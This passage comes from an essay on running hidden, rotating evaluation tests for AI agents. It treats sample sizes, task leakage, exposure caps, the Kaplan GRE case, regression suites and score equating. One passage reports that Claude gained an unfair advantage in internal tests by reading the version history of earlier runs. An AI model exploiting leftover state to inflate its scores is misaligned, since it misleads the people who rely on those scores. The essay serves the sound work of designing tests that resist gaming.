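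GPT-4o preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers in 50.7% of cases, and Claude preferred the one trained on Claude's answers in 60.9%. The choice of judge moved the result by about 12 percentage points and changed the winner.

The post concludes that both judges were biased and gives a figure for each, but both figures come from the same 93-vote difference between the judges. Claude may have favoured its own model while GPT-4o was neutral, or GPT-4o may have favoured a weaker model just enough to produce a tie. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The judges were language models, so the experiment offers only indirect evidence about human experts.

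The refund company would have the same problem if the senior employee who writes sample replies for training also approved the answers in the hidden test. Two easy fixes are to give these jobs to different people and to use different language models to generate training data and to grade. The post suggests that data companies publish a statement of financial interests and set up barriers between departments, like those that regulators require in finance.

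Builders can also make their models look better by choosing which scores to publish. Truong and colleagues cite reports that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on anonymous answers, and published only the best score. Any report of a score on a hidden test should therefore state how many versions the evaluators scored.

### Private content, public design

The main answer to these objections is to keep the questions private and make the design public, as Truong and colleagues recommend. Similarly, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's industry department, calls for evaluators to disclose enough for others to understand and trust the results.

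People can judge the SAT without reading it, because there are published comparisons of its scores with college grades and outside specialists review how individual questions perform. The refund company could similarly compare each month's test score with the share of refunds that staff had to correct the following month. If the score keeps rising but that share doesn't fall, something is wrong with the test. A year gives only twelve data points, so the comparison would reveal only a clear failure.

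NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test works in a similar way. Vendors submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them all under the same conditions on images that it keeps secret, often even after the evaluation ends. It publishes detailed results, including differences in accuracy between demographic groups. NIST (2026) has since started a voluntary programme that tests AI models on hidden data in a similar closed environment.

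These examples are only partly reassuring for an in-house test. Truong and colleagues rate the face recognition test's design as moderately open, and attribute much of the test's credibility to NIST's status as a government body with no commercial stake. The refund company's evaluators, by contrast, work for the company whose product they test. Publishing the design also doesn't reveal individual mistakes, such as a wrong refund amount in an approved answer.

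Truong and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers would rather publish everything and deal with contamination by constantly adding new tasks. Openness has helped in practice. CAISI describes how, after someone found a loophole in SWE-bench, others could use the published transcripts to work out how far it had affected the ranking. CAISI suggests that evaluators with a hidden test share a representative subset of the tasks to get some of this benefit.

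Evaluators can also release tasks after retiring them. Builders and managers can then look for mistakes, and the hash published before the round lets them confirm that these are the tasks the evaluators used. But they may find mistakes too late. A builder might discover in December that the scorer wrongly failed the agent on 6 of October's 50 tasks, which made the October score 12 percentage points too low. By then, the company may already have cancelled a release because of that score.

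An independent reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement can find such mistakes sooner. If 28 of the 500 tasks are faulty, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has only about a 5% chance of seeing none of the faulty ones. A clean sample is therefore good evidence that fewer than about 6% of the tasks are faulty. It is better still to add the tasks that even the best version keeps failing, as OpenAI did, and some transcripts of passes, which can reveal an overly lenient scorer.

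The reviewer also needs to be independent of the people under review. MINT Research quotes Miles Brundage, who heads AVERI, on a possible rule that "auditees can pay but not select". At the refund company, the board could choose the reviewer and the fee could come from the product budget. The reviewer can report, without quoting any tasks, how many they read, how they chose them, how many were faulty and how much the corrections changed the score.

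## How many tasks should each round use, and how soon should they be replaced?

Larger rounds give steadier scores, but they may also expose more tasks to builders. The refund company draws 50 tasks a month from a pool of 500, and its agent's true pass rate is 40%. Whether 50 tasks are enough depends on how small a change the company needs to detect.

### How far luck moves the score

With n independent tasks and a true pass rate p, the standard error is

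√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 50 tasks and an expected score of 40%, the standard error is about 7 points. The score will fall between about 26% and 54% in nineteen months out of twenty, even if the agent doesn't change.

Comparing two months is harder, because both scores contain luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of tasks needed to detect a gain of δ:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · V/δ²

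V is the variance of the difference between the two versions on one task. The two z values depend on the error rates the company accepts. They are 1.96 and 0.84 if it accepts a false alarm 5% of the time and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of size δ (80% power).

Suppose a new version raises the true pass rate from 40% to 45%, and the evaluators test the old version on March's draw and the new one on April's. V is then 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.55, or about 0.49, and n is roughly 1,500 tasks per draw. With 50 tasks per draw, the company would detect this gain only about 8% of the time, barely above the 5% false alarm rate. A monthly comparison of that size would reliably detect only true gains of about 27 points or more.

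Running both versions on the same draw helps a lot, because a hard task then counts against both. Only the tasks on which the versions differ add noise. If the new version fixes a share f of the tasks and breaks a share b,

V = f + b − (f − b)²

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured this variance for more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most tests it was close to p(1 − p), about half of what two separate draws would give. At that variance, the refund agent needs about 750 tasks in one draw instead of 1,500 in each of two. Two versions of the same agent may be more alike than the pairs Wang measured. If the new version passes 10% of tasks that the old one failed and fails 5% that the old one passed, about 460 tasks are enough.

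The evaluators can lower the number further without exposing any more tasks by running each task K times and averaging the results. Part of the noise comes from the agent's randomness, and part from which tasks the draw included. Averaging divides the first part by K but does not change the second.

Wang found that in paired comparisons, the model's or agent's own randomness usually adds more error than the choice of problems. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the standard error from the choice of problems was typically less than half of that from randomness in the answers. If the ratio is exactly half for the refund agent, running each task ten times reduces the number of tasks needed from 750 to about 210. The company would pay for 4,200 runs instead of 1,500, but it would put about 540 fewer tasks at risk. With its usual 50 tasks, ten runs of each would let it detect gains of about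 10 points, compared with 19 for single runs.

The ratio may well differ for agents that handle refunds. The evaluators can find out by running one draw ten times and checking how often individual tasks switch between pass and fail.

Miller advises against reducing variance by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. In one example, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. At temperature zero, every question becomes a certain pass or a certain fail, which triples the part of the variance that more runs cannot remove. Lowering the temperature also means testing a different agent from the one customers use.

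All these figures assume tasks are independent. Suppose the 50 tasks come from ten templates, five from each, and the agent always passes all five or fails all five. The draw then contains only ten independent results, and the standard error is over 15 points. Miller found that allowing for related questions roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but raised it by only about 10% on another. The evaluators can avoid most of this increase by taking no more than one or two tasks from each template.

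Reported error bars are probably too narrow in general. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing, who found that the standard errors in typical pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If that held here, the real standard error would be between 12 and 17 points instead of 7.

Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new test, based on an example that needs 969 to detect a three-point difference. The 969 seems to be a mistake. Miller says pairing reduces the variance from 1/6 to 1/9, but at the example's correlation of 0.5 it should fall to 1/12. The corrected figure is about 730, still far more than an in-house team is likely to draw each month.

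### How fast the pool becomes known

Suppose builders see each draw after the round, and the evaluators return all the tasks to the pool. A given task escapes one draw of k tasks from a pool of N with probability 1 − k/N, so the share of the pool that builders have seen after t rounds is, on average,

1 − (1 − k/N)^t

If each monthly round draws 50 tasks at random from a pool of 500, 10% of the pool will have been used at least once after one month, 47% after six and 72% after twelve. The twelve-month figure rises to 93% if each round draws 100 tasks, and is still 46% if each draws 25.

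If builders coach every task they have seen, the expected score rises by 0.6 points for each percentage point of the draw they recognise. By the second month it has risen six points to 46%, but nobody would notice because the gain is smaller than the standard error. After twelve rounds the expected score is about 83%.

Using each task only once removes that gain, but the evaluators then have to write 600 new tasks a year to keep the pool full.

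Most companies will want something in between, and the right replacement rate depends mainly on how many tasks leak. Suppose each use of a task gives it a chance e of reaching the builders, and the evaluators retire it after u uses. Once the rotation reaches a steady state, each draw contains equal numbers of tasks on their first use, second use and so on. Builders don't know a task on its first use, and on its j-th use they know it with probability 1 − (1 − e)^(j − 1). Averaging this probability over all u uses gives the expected share of the draw that builders know. For a draw of k tasks, the evaluators have to write k/u new tasks per round.

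| Uses before retirement | New tasks a month | Points added to the score if 10% of tasks leak at each use | Points added if builders see every draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 3 | 30 |
| 3 | 17 | 6 | 40 |
| 5 | 10 | 11 | 48 |

If builders see every task drawn for a round, each task should be used only once. If about a tenth of the tasks leak each time they are used, using each task twice halves the number that must be written but adds about three points to the score. The company could accept that for a monthly decision, where the score has a standard error of seven points. The added points matter more in a yearly average, because averaging twelve months reduces the standard error to about two points but doesn't reduce the effect of the leak.

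These figures don't depend on the size of the pool. A larger pool only delays the problem, since each task waits longer for its next use, and it gives tasks more time to go out of date. If 25 of 500 tasks leave each month, a task stays in the pool for 20 months on average.

The evaluators can estimate e from the marked names and decoy tasks described in the previous section. Until they have an estimate, using each task only once is safer. Retiring tasks early also limits how much builders can learn from scores alone, an effect the table does not include.

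A company can also hold fewer, larger rounds. Three rounds of 200 tasks a year use as many tasks as twelve rounds of 50. With ten paired runs of each task, the larger rounds can detect gains as small as about 5 points, compared with about 10 for the smaller ones. Larger rounds are therefore the better use of those 600 tasks for a company that releases a major version every four months and can do without a monthly figure from the hidden test.

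### When builders learn what the evaluators like to ask

Even if no task repeats, builders who see past draws can work out what the evaluators tend to test. If a year of draws contains no gift exchanges, builders will stop working on them. Truong and colleagues extend their model of the secret test to cover this. In their one-round version, secrecy works if builders expect the test to match customers' needs. Over many rounds, builders replace that expectation with what they have observed.

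In the model, builders start with the right idea of what customers need. After t rounds of k tasks they have seen kt of them, and they give those observations a weight of

kt/(kt + |F|)

where |F| is the number of different tasks that matter to customers, including those nobody at the company has thought of. The remaining weight stays on their original idea. The loss to the evaluators is at most 4B times this fraction, where B is again 1 for scores from 0 to 100%.

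Suppose 1,000 different tasks matter, twice as many as the pool holds. With 50 tasks a month, observation makes up 37.5% of the builders' belief after a year and half of it after 20 months. With five tasks a month, the same shift takes ten times as long. The guarantee stops being informative much earlier, because from the seventh month the formula allows a loss of more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. The bound therefore shows that leakage depends on the product of k and t, but it is little help in estimating how much the company would actually lose.

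The remedy in the model is for evaluators to keep correcting what they test. In each round, they discover a gap, with larger gaps more likely to come to light, and shift a share ρ of the test's weight to that kind of task and others like it. Suppose customers complain that the agent mishandles gift exchanges. With ρ = 0.05, 5% of the next test's weight goes to gift exchanges and similar requests, and everything else shrinks by 5%. Leaving out the constant, the expected loss is then at most the smaller of

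kt/(kt + |F|) and (1 − ρ)^t · √(D₀/2) + ε

D₀ measures how far the original test was from customers' needs, and ε is an error that remains because each correction is approximate. The first expression is smaller early on, since builders have seen too little to exploit. The second becomes smaller later, because the test they are learning about has improved. At ρ = 0.05, the original mismatch falls to 54% of its starting size after twelve rounds.

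That is about the fastest the refund company could manage if it replaces 25 of its 500 tasks each month, and only if all 25 fill gaps. Replacing returns tasks with more returns tasks protects against leaked answers but leaves ρ at zero. Truong and colleagues suggest several ways to find gaps, including user reports of failures, regular audits of what the test covers, and checks on whether different subsets of tasks rank the versions differently. They concede that adding tasks is often the bottleneck. HELM, a large public collection of language-model tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years while researchers published hundreds a year.

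Truong and colleagues ran their MMLU-Pro simulation, with the same 400 tasks and eight skills, for 200 rounds to see whether the pattern held. Without correction, the loss kept growing, and faster when the evaluator used more tasks per round. With ρ at 0.1 or 0.2, the loss rose at first and then fell. The worst combination was many tasks per round with hardly any correction, which they say is the default for many public benchmarks. In a later simulation, described in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) found that moving to private tests brought scores closer to user satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few.

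### A formula for the best number of tasks

Truong and colleagues also derive the number of tasks per round that balances noise against leakage. They add the variance of the score to the long-run leakage:

L(k) = σ²/k + k/(ρ|F| + k)

Here σ² is the variance of the score on a single task. The second term levels off because old observations go stale as the test changes. Setting the derivative to zero gives

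k* = σρ|F|/(√(ρ|F|) − σ)

provided that ρ|F| is greater than σ². If it is smaller, the formula favours as many tasks as possible.

For the refund company, σ² is 0.24, so σ is about 0.49. With ρ = 0.05 and |F| = 1,000, ρ|F| is 50, and the best k is 0.49 × 50/(7.07 − 0.49), or about four tasks a month. A test of four tasks has a standard error of over 24 percentage points, so it couldn't reliably distinguish an agent that passes 40% of the time from one that passes 80%.

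The formula gives such a small number because it adds a squared quantity to an unsquared one with equal weight. A standard error of 24 points looks terrible to a manager, but its variance is only 0.06, which counts the same in the formula as six points of lost coverage. At 50 tasks the variance is 0.005, while the leakage term, a worst case taken from the upper bound on the loss, is 0.5. A company could weight the variance by the harm a wrong release decision would do, but then the answer would depend mostly on that weight.

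The simulation gives little reason to trust the exact value either. With ρ = 0.01, the formula gave 9.7 tasks, but the simulated optimum was 3. With ρ = 0.1, it gave 11.5, but the optimum was 34. Truong and colleagues still call the formula a serviceable rule, because they consider the first result close enough and found that a wide range of k did nearly as well as the optimum in the second case. But they set σ to √2, and σ can't exceed 0.5 for scores between 0 and 1. With the refund agent's σ, the formula would have given one task in the first case and three in the second.

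The direction of the result is more believable than the number. Evaluators who find and fill gaps quickly can use more tasks in each round, because what builders learn from a round soon goes out of date.

### Capping how often a question appears

Companies that run exams for people faced this problem decades ago, when they began to offer tests on computers all year round. A computerised adaptive test chooses each question according to the answers so far, usually picking the one that will give the most information about the candidate. Unless it is constrained, the program keeps choosing the same few questions. In *Maximum information stratification method for controlling item exposure in computerized adaptive testing*, Barrada, Mazuela and Olea point out that this wastes the money spent on the unused questions and lets candidates pass the frequently used ones on to each other.

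Paper exams had avoided this with rules on reusing test forms and retaking the test. *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm CAT* (1993), a report from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), explains that continuous testing from an expensive pool needed new strategies. One was a method that Sympson and Hetter proposed in 1985, which caps the share of candidates who see any one question:

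1. The test company simulates many candidates and records how often the program selects each question.
2. It gives each question that goes over the cap a probability of being shown when selected. If the cap is 20% and the program selects a question for half the candidates, the probability is 0.4.
3. During the real test, the program shows a selected question with that probability. Otherwise it skips to the next best one.
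4. Skipping one question makes others more common, so the company repeats the simulation and adjusts the probabilities until no question exceeds the cap.

The refund company's draw gives every task a 10% chance of being picked each month, so it needs no cap as long as all its strata are the same size. Suppose the company adds a stratum of only ten gift-exchange tasks and draws five of them each month. Each of these tasks has a 50% chance of being picked, and builders who see the draws will know almost 90% of them after three months. A 10% cap would limit the new stratum to one task a month until the evaluators have written more.

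Later research found weaknesses in the method. Ariel, Veldkamp and van der Linden (2004), in *Constructing rotating item pools for constrained adaptive testing*, note that probabilistic caps don't make rarely used questions appear more often. They divide the whole stock into smaller pools with a similar mix of content and difficulty, and rotate those. *Comparison of methods for controlling maximum exposure rates in computerized adaptive testing* (2009) ranked Sympson and Hetter's method last of three at controlling exposure. Newer methods update the probabilities automatically as candidates take the test. Van der Linden and Choi refine one of these methods in *Improving Item-Exposure Control in Adaptive Testing*.

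A cap also offers limited protection against people who work together. *Severity of Organized Item Theft in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Yi, Zhang and Chang, 2006) compared three ways of choosing questions and found that picking the most informative one under a Sympson-Hetter cap was the most vulnerable to organised theft. The damage could be very severe, especially if the thieves took the test soon after a question pool came into use.

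### How Kaplan rebuilt part of the GRE

ETS had learned this from experience in 1994. It ran the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which many American universities use for graduate admissions, and had introduced an adaptive version in November 1993. Kaplan, a test-preparation company, sent employees to take it and remember what they could. ETS later sued Kaplan for copyright infringement, and the judge's opinion, Motz (1997), in *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd*, describes what happened.

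ETS used one pool of questions continuously until the end of September 1994 and then switched to a second. Three Kaplan employees took the test between late October and mid-November, and their lists of questions overlapped heavily. Kaplan sent fifteen more, and by early December it had compiled about 200 questions then in use, or only about eleven different questions per person. In May, ETS had assured a New York State Senate committee that the exam was secure because it used many pools at the same time.

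FairTest, a group critical of standardised testing, reports in *ETS and Test Cheating* that court documents show two ETS test developers warned a year before the launch that candidates might each memorise part of the pool and combine what they knew.

It is unclear how much of the pool Kaplan recovered. The Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994) reports Kaplan's claim of 70 to 80%, which would mean a pool of fewer than 300 questions. But *Computerized GRE halted* (1995), in the student newspaper The Dartmouth, reports a Kaplan manager's statement that ETS had expanded the pool from 600 questions to 1,000 after the first complaint. The 200 questions Kaplan recovered would be only a third of 600. Both figures come from Kaplan, which had a commercial interest in discrediting the test, and they may not refer to the same pool.

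ETS suspended the exam for the last week of December, cut the number of testing days for much of 1995, began rotating question pools and sped up work on new ones. It also studied how much candidates gain from knowing questions in advance. ETS and Kaplan settled the lawsuit in January 1998, with Kaplan agreeing to pay $150,000 and stop memorising and reproducing ETS questions (Viadero, 1998, *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*).

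The second pool was only about ten weeks old when Kaplan finished its list. ETS had replaced every question in October, but it then gave the test almost every day, so the pool's age was a poor measure of how much of it had been exposed. The refund company would make the same mistake if it refreshed its pool once a year and let a coding agent request a hidden evaluation every night. If the agent could read each night's tasks afterwards, it would see 72% of the pool in twelve days.

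## What are retired tasks good for, and how do scores stay comparable?

A task that builders have read can no longer show that the agent has improved, because they may have coached the agent on it, but it can still show that something has broken. If October's version paid a refund correctly and November's version doesn't, the builders have probably broken something, whether or not they knew the task. The refund company should therefore keep its retired tasks and run them as a regression suite.

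Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates two kinds of test. Capability tests start with a low pass rate and show what an agent can't yet do. Regression tests should pass nearly 100% of the time, so any drop is a warning. Tasks "graduate" to the regression suite once the agent does well on them. Tasks from a hidden pool, however, are usually retired because they have been exposed, so many leave the pool before the agent can pass them. At a pass rate of 40%, the agent fails about 30 of each month's 50 tasks. Builders can use the failed tasks for development and add each one to the regression suite once the agent passes it reliably.

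A few passes are not enough to establish that. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate will pass three runs in a row 42% of the time. It will pass ten in a row only 6% of the time, so requiring ten clean runs for entry is safer.

### What a failure shows and what a pass can hide

Even a healthy agent fails some regression tasks by chance. If it passes each of 200 tasks 99% of the time, a full run has two failures on average, and only 13% of runs have none. A rule that blocks a change after any failure would block 87% of harmless changes.

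Rerunning a failed task until it passes can hide a real drop in its pass rate, because a task that has dropped to 60% will pass at least once in three attempts 94% of the time. It is better to run the task ten more times and investigate if it fails more than once. This rule detects a drop to 60% about 95% of the time and raises a false alarm about 0.4% of the time for a task still at 99%.

A failure can also come from a change outside the agent. The provider may have altered the hosted model, or a change in the returns policy may have made the approved answer wrong. Anthropic recommends starting every run from a clean environment, because leftover files or exhausted memory can make many tasks fail together. Leftovers can also raise scores. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history of earlier runs. The evaluators can check for outside causes by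 running the agent's last released version on the same night. If it fails the same tasks, the builders' latest change probably didn't cause the failures.

Passes are harder to interpret than failures. If a builder has put the approved answer to a returns task into the prompt, the agent will keep passing that task even after someone breaks the tool that looks up purchase dates. A suite at 100% is therefore weak evidence that the agent has kept all its old abilities. The evaluators can generate a new variant of the task for each run, with a different date and price. If the agent passes the original but fails most of the variants, it has learned the original's answer but not the returns policy.

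### Running the suite on every change

Many software teams use continuous integration, in which automatic checks run whenever someone proposes a change to the shared code. Guidance on Anthropic's academy website applies this to agents. A team collects 20 to 50 real tasks and runs them on a schedule and whenever someone changes the agent's instructions or other configuration. If the pass rate drops, someone reviews the change before it goes in. The team responsible for a failure in production writes a test for it, and that test stays in the suite.

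In the guidance's worked example, a coding agent at an insurer has to add debug logging to a service that reports claim status, and its instruction file forbids logging full responses. Someone deletes that line because other safeguards already keep fields tagged as personal data out of the logs. The agent then logs an untagged free-text field that holds a customer's name and phone number. The check for tagged fields passes, but another check written for this task finds the problem and blocks the change. The test works even though the builders could have read it, because nobody had set out to break this rule.

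Builders may read the suite, but the agent under test should not. Anthropic's script copies the checks to a separate folder before any run and deletes them from the agent's working copy.

### Rules for retirement

The refund company needs a rule for each way in which a hidden task can stop being useful:

| What happened | What the evaluators do |
|---|---|
| A builder saw the task, its transcript or its individual result | Retire it at once |
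| Its marked name turned up in a ticket, a prompt or training data | Retire it at once and search for others that leaked the same way |
| It reached the planned number of uses | Retire it after the round |
| The company changed the policy it tests | Correct it and keep it hidden if no builder has seen it |
| No version has ever passed it | Check the task and its scorer for faults |
| Every version passes it | Keep it until it reaches the planned number of uses |

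The fifth rule follows Anthropic's observation that when a leading model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken. The last rule differs from common practice in public benchmarks. *Continuous Benchmarks*, an essay from the makers of Terminal-Bench, a test for agents that work through a command line, recommends dropping tasks that agents have mastered so that the benchmark stays difficult. But if a third of customers ask easy questions, an in-house test without them understates how many customers the agent can help, and the agent's score falls each time the evaluators remove an easy question.

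A retired task never returns to the pool. Even if builders forget it, copies remain in tickets and old prompts, and a model fine-tuned on it may retain the answer. Builders also reject versions that fail the regression suite, so returning the suite's tasks to the pool would raise the score without any improvement in the agent.

The evaluators store each retired task with its approved answer, environment, checker and version number, the reason it was retired, and the result of every earlier run. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes how researchers use such results on single questions to estimate how hard each question is and how well it separates strong systems from weak ones.

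The version number tells the evaluators which old results they can still use. Terminal-Bench distinguishes three sizes of change:

- After a patch, which doesn't meaningfully affect scores, evaluators reuse the old results. Correcting a typing error in a comment is an example.
- After a minor change, which affects only the checker, they regrade the saved output without running the agent again.
- After a major change, such as a new order database, they run the agent again.

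Evaluators can regrade a run only if they saved its transcript and the final state of the database. Regrading can change a score a great deal. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where one checker rejected 96.12 because the listed answer was 96.124991…. The score was 95% after a researcher corrected this and other faults and ran the model in a less restrictive agent program.

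Evaluators should also test any task they have edited. Terminal-Bench runs three checks: a reference solution must pass, an agent that does nothing must fail, and an agent told to cheat must fail. The do-nothing check matters more than it seems for refund tasks. When the right decision is to refuse a refund, an agent that does nothing leaves the order database in the correct state, so the checker has to examine the agent's reply as well.

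Builders can read a retired task once evaluators have tested every version in that round and settled the scores. Terminal-Bench recommends releasing tasks early so that users can report faults, since the median task in its version 3.0 has 20 files and 4,000 lines of code, too much to check at a glance. That advice suits the regression suite but would defeat the purpose of the hidden pool.

If the company retires all 50 tasks each month, the suite could grow by 600 a year. At two minutes per task, running all 600 takes 20 hours. The company can run a core of 20 to 50 on every change and the rest each week. It can delete tasks about policies it no longer has, keep only one task from each template, and switch tasks to monthly runs if they haven't failed for a year. Builders should not be able to delete a task because the current version fails it, since a few such deletions would leave only tasks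 that the current version passes.

### Using retired tasks to detect coaching

Suppose the current agent scores 62% on 50 retired tasks and 44% on 50 fresh ones. The 18-point gap looks like coaching, but its standard error is

√(0.62 × 0.38/50 + 0.44 × 0.56/50) ≈ 9.8 points

So the gap is about 1.8 standard errors, which chance alone could produce. The retired tasks may also be easier, for example because customers' complaints have become more complicated since the evaluators wrote those tasks.

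The evaluators can estimate the difference in difficulty by running an older frozen version on both sets. That version must date from before the builders saw any of the retired tasks, because a later one may have had the same coaching. If the older version scores 60% and 42%, its gap is also 18 points, and difficulty explains the whole difference. If it scores 46% and 42%, difficulty explains only about four points, which leaves 14 for coaching.

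Those 14 points are still uncertain. Suppose the current agent passes ten retired tasks that the older one failed and fails two that the older one passed, while on the fresh tasks it gains four and loses three. The standard error is then about 8.4 points, so the evidence is no stronger than before, though it is now about coaching alone. With 200 tasks in each set and the same proportions, the standard error would fall to 4.2 points and the result would be convincing.

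If builders were allowed to read the retired tasks, the gap between scores on retired and new tasks shows how much of their work on the suite failed to carry over to new cases. That is useful to know and doesn't imply wrongdoing. If the evaluators retired the tasks on schedule and hadn't yet released them, a gap suggests a leak.

To make the comparison cleaner, the evaluators could release a random 25 of the 50 tasks due to retire each month and keep the other 25 sealed. The two halves would be equally hard on average, so any lasting gap between them would come from exposure. After a year, each group would have 300 tasks, enough to measure the gap with a standard error of about four points. The builders would have to wait for the sealed half until the year's comparison is finished.

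### Putting two rounds on one scale

Retired tasks can't show whether the agent has improved since March, and scores on fresh tasks depend partly on how hard each draw is. Exam companies face the same problem when they issue a new form of a test. They solve it by equating, which converts scores on one form to the scale of another, often using anchor tasks that appear in both.

Suppose each monthly draw contains 20 anchors and 30 new tasks:

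| | Version A in March | Version B in April |
|---|---|---|
| 20 anchor tasks | 10 passed (50%) | 12 passed (60%) |
| 30 other tasks | 12 passed (40%) | 12 passed (40%) |
| Whole test | 22 passed (44%) | 24 passed (48%) |

The raw score rose by four points, but the score on the anchors, which didn't change, rose by ten. If April's other tasks had been as easy as March's, the score on them should also have risen by about ten points. It stayed flat, so those tasks were probably about ten points harder. Version B would have passed about 15 of March's 30 non-anchor tasks. Adding the 12 anchors it passed gives an equated score of 27 out of 50, or 54%.

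With only 20 anchors, this correction is very rough. If version B gained three anchors and lost one, the standard error of the ten-point rise is about ten points.

Reuse is the more serious problem. Anchors must appear in several rounds to link those rounds, and each appearance may expose the anchors. If each use leaks 10% of the anchors that are still secret, builders will know roughly 69% of them by the twelfth month. Leaked anchors also distort scores more than other leaked tasks do. Suppose the agent hasn't changed since March, but builders have coached it on five of the 20 anchors. The anchor score rises from 50% to 62.5% on average. The raw score on the whole test rises by five points, but the equated score rises by 12.5 because the calculation treats the other 30 tasks as having become harder.

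Testing companies discard anchors that behave oddly. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues, 2026) describes how Duolingo linked four quarters of its English test, each with tens of thousands of questions and hundreds of thousands of test-takers. The program analyses each quarter separately, then looks for a straight-line conversion that lines up the anchors, which are the questions the quarters have in common. It drops the worst-fitting 10% and tries again, up to five times. The resulting difficulty estimates had a correlation of 0.998 with those from a single analysis of all the data. Jewsbury and colleagues don't expect every anchor to behave identically in each period, only the set as a whole. The screen can therefore cope with a few leaked anchors, but if builders coach most of them, the uncoached ones will look like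 the outliers.

### Using an old agent as the anchor

Anchors can be test-takers as well as tasks. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that in educational testing, two forms of a test can be linked by shared questions or shared test-takers. Shared test-takers provide a much more robust link when they are language models, because models can answer every question and people rarely can. A frozen agent also has no memory of the last test if the evaluators reset it.

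The refund company could choose one old version as its reference and run it ten times on each of the 500 hidden tasks. Suppose the reference passes 40% of these runs but only 34% of those on April's 50 tasks. April's draw is then about six points harder than average, and a new version that scores 44% on it would score about 50% on a typical draw. Randomness in the reference's answers adds an error of only about two points to this correction. This method takes 5,000 runs at the start, plus ten for each new task, and no task has to appear in two rounds.

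This largely removes the conflict between linking and secrecy if the reference uses an open-weight model running on the company's own machines. A provider could also withdraw a hosted model, which would end the comparison.

The correction assumes that tasks that are hard for the reference are about equally hard for the new version, and that strong and weak versions need the same correction in points. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found evidence against the second assumption in a public test. METR, a research organisation, estimates an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. Across the seven systems with results on both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of METR's test, the new horizons rose 1.206 times as fast as the old ones on a logarithmic scale (95% confidence interval 1.021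 to 1.390). A system with twice another's horizon on the old version would therefore have about 2.3 times the other's horizon on the new one, so no fixed correction would convert all the scores.

Costa's method treats the old results as exact, and seven systems is a small sample. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from a fixed correction would take 23 to 31 systems scored on both sets of tasks. The company can't keep that many old agents, but keeping three or four, from weak to strong, would at least show whether April's draw was harder for all of them by a similar amount.

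### Item response theory in outline

Item response theory, the standard statistical approach in large exam programmes, estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each test-taker together. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, in which the chance of passing depends only on ability θ minus difficulty b, as Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) explains:

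P(pass) = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

An agent with an ability of 0 passes a task of difficulty 0 half the time and a task of difficulty 1 about 27% of the time. So if it scores 50% on an easy draw and 27% on a hard one, the model can assign it the same ability both times. Fuller versions also include a task's discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong agents from weak ones, and the chance of guessing correctly.

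New tasks need difficulty estimates on the same scale as the old ones. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) defines the scale by having a panel of models answer a set of anchor tasks. The set includes only tasks that at least one panel model passes between 20% and 80% of the time, because other tasks reveal little about the panel's ability. The same panel then answers new tasks to place them on the scale. *Growing Pains*, by Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, similarly holds earlier estimates fixed while adding new datasets.

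The refund company's main obstacle is that it has too few test-takers. An exam company has thousands, while the refund company may have a dozen versions of one agent. Costa cites simulations in which small or clustered groups of models made difficulty estimates and rankings unstable.

The results can also confuse managers. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, notes that two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates if they fail tasks with different discrimination. The Rasch model avoids this on a shared set of tasks because every task counts equally. For a small company, the frozen reference is easier to explain and probably nearly as good.

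### When the scale itself changes

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines several tests into one score for each language model. On 6 August 2026, under version 4.1.1, Claude Opus 5 scored 63, the highest of any model (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In September, under version 4.3, it scored 51.

The tests had changed in between. Version 4.2, which Artificial Analysis announced on 4 September, added two tests of professional work, removed a science test that the best models had mastered, corrected answer keys and changed the weights. Version 4.3 replaced a set of banking tasks with broader office workflows and moved to a harder edition of Terminal-Bench. Artificial Analysis's version history also lists two smaller revisions in September, which changed the models that judge some answers and the way the index calculates ratings, and version 5 in October.

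The top score fell from 63 in the August announcement to 53 in September's, even though the two new leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each beat Opus 5 by two points under version 4.3. A reader who missed the change in version numbers would conclude that the best models had become worse. Even a better grader can move the scores. They rose slightly with version 4.1.1, which mainly updated the grading models and one test.

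Artificial Analysis had good reasons for the changes, including that some tests were saturated and that it wanted to give more weight to private ones. It had held back updates to keep the index stable during major model launches, but then decided that the index was at risk of losing its relevance. It fixes the scale of one of the new tests by giving a reference model, GPT-5.5 at medium effort, a rating of 1,000.

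The refund company should print the version of its pool and checker next to every score. When it changes either, it can run the current agent with both the old and new versions and publish both scores. If the agent scores 48% with the old checker and 41% with the new one, managers can see that the checker caused the seven-point drop.

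## Do hidden and refreshed tasks give truer scores in practice?

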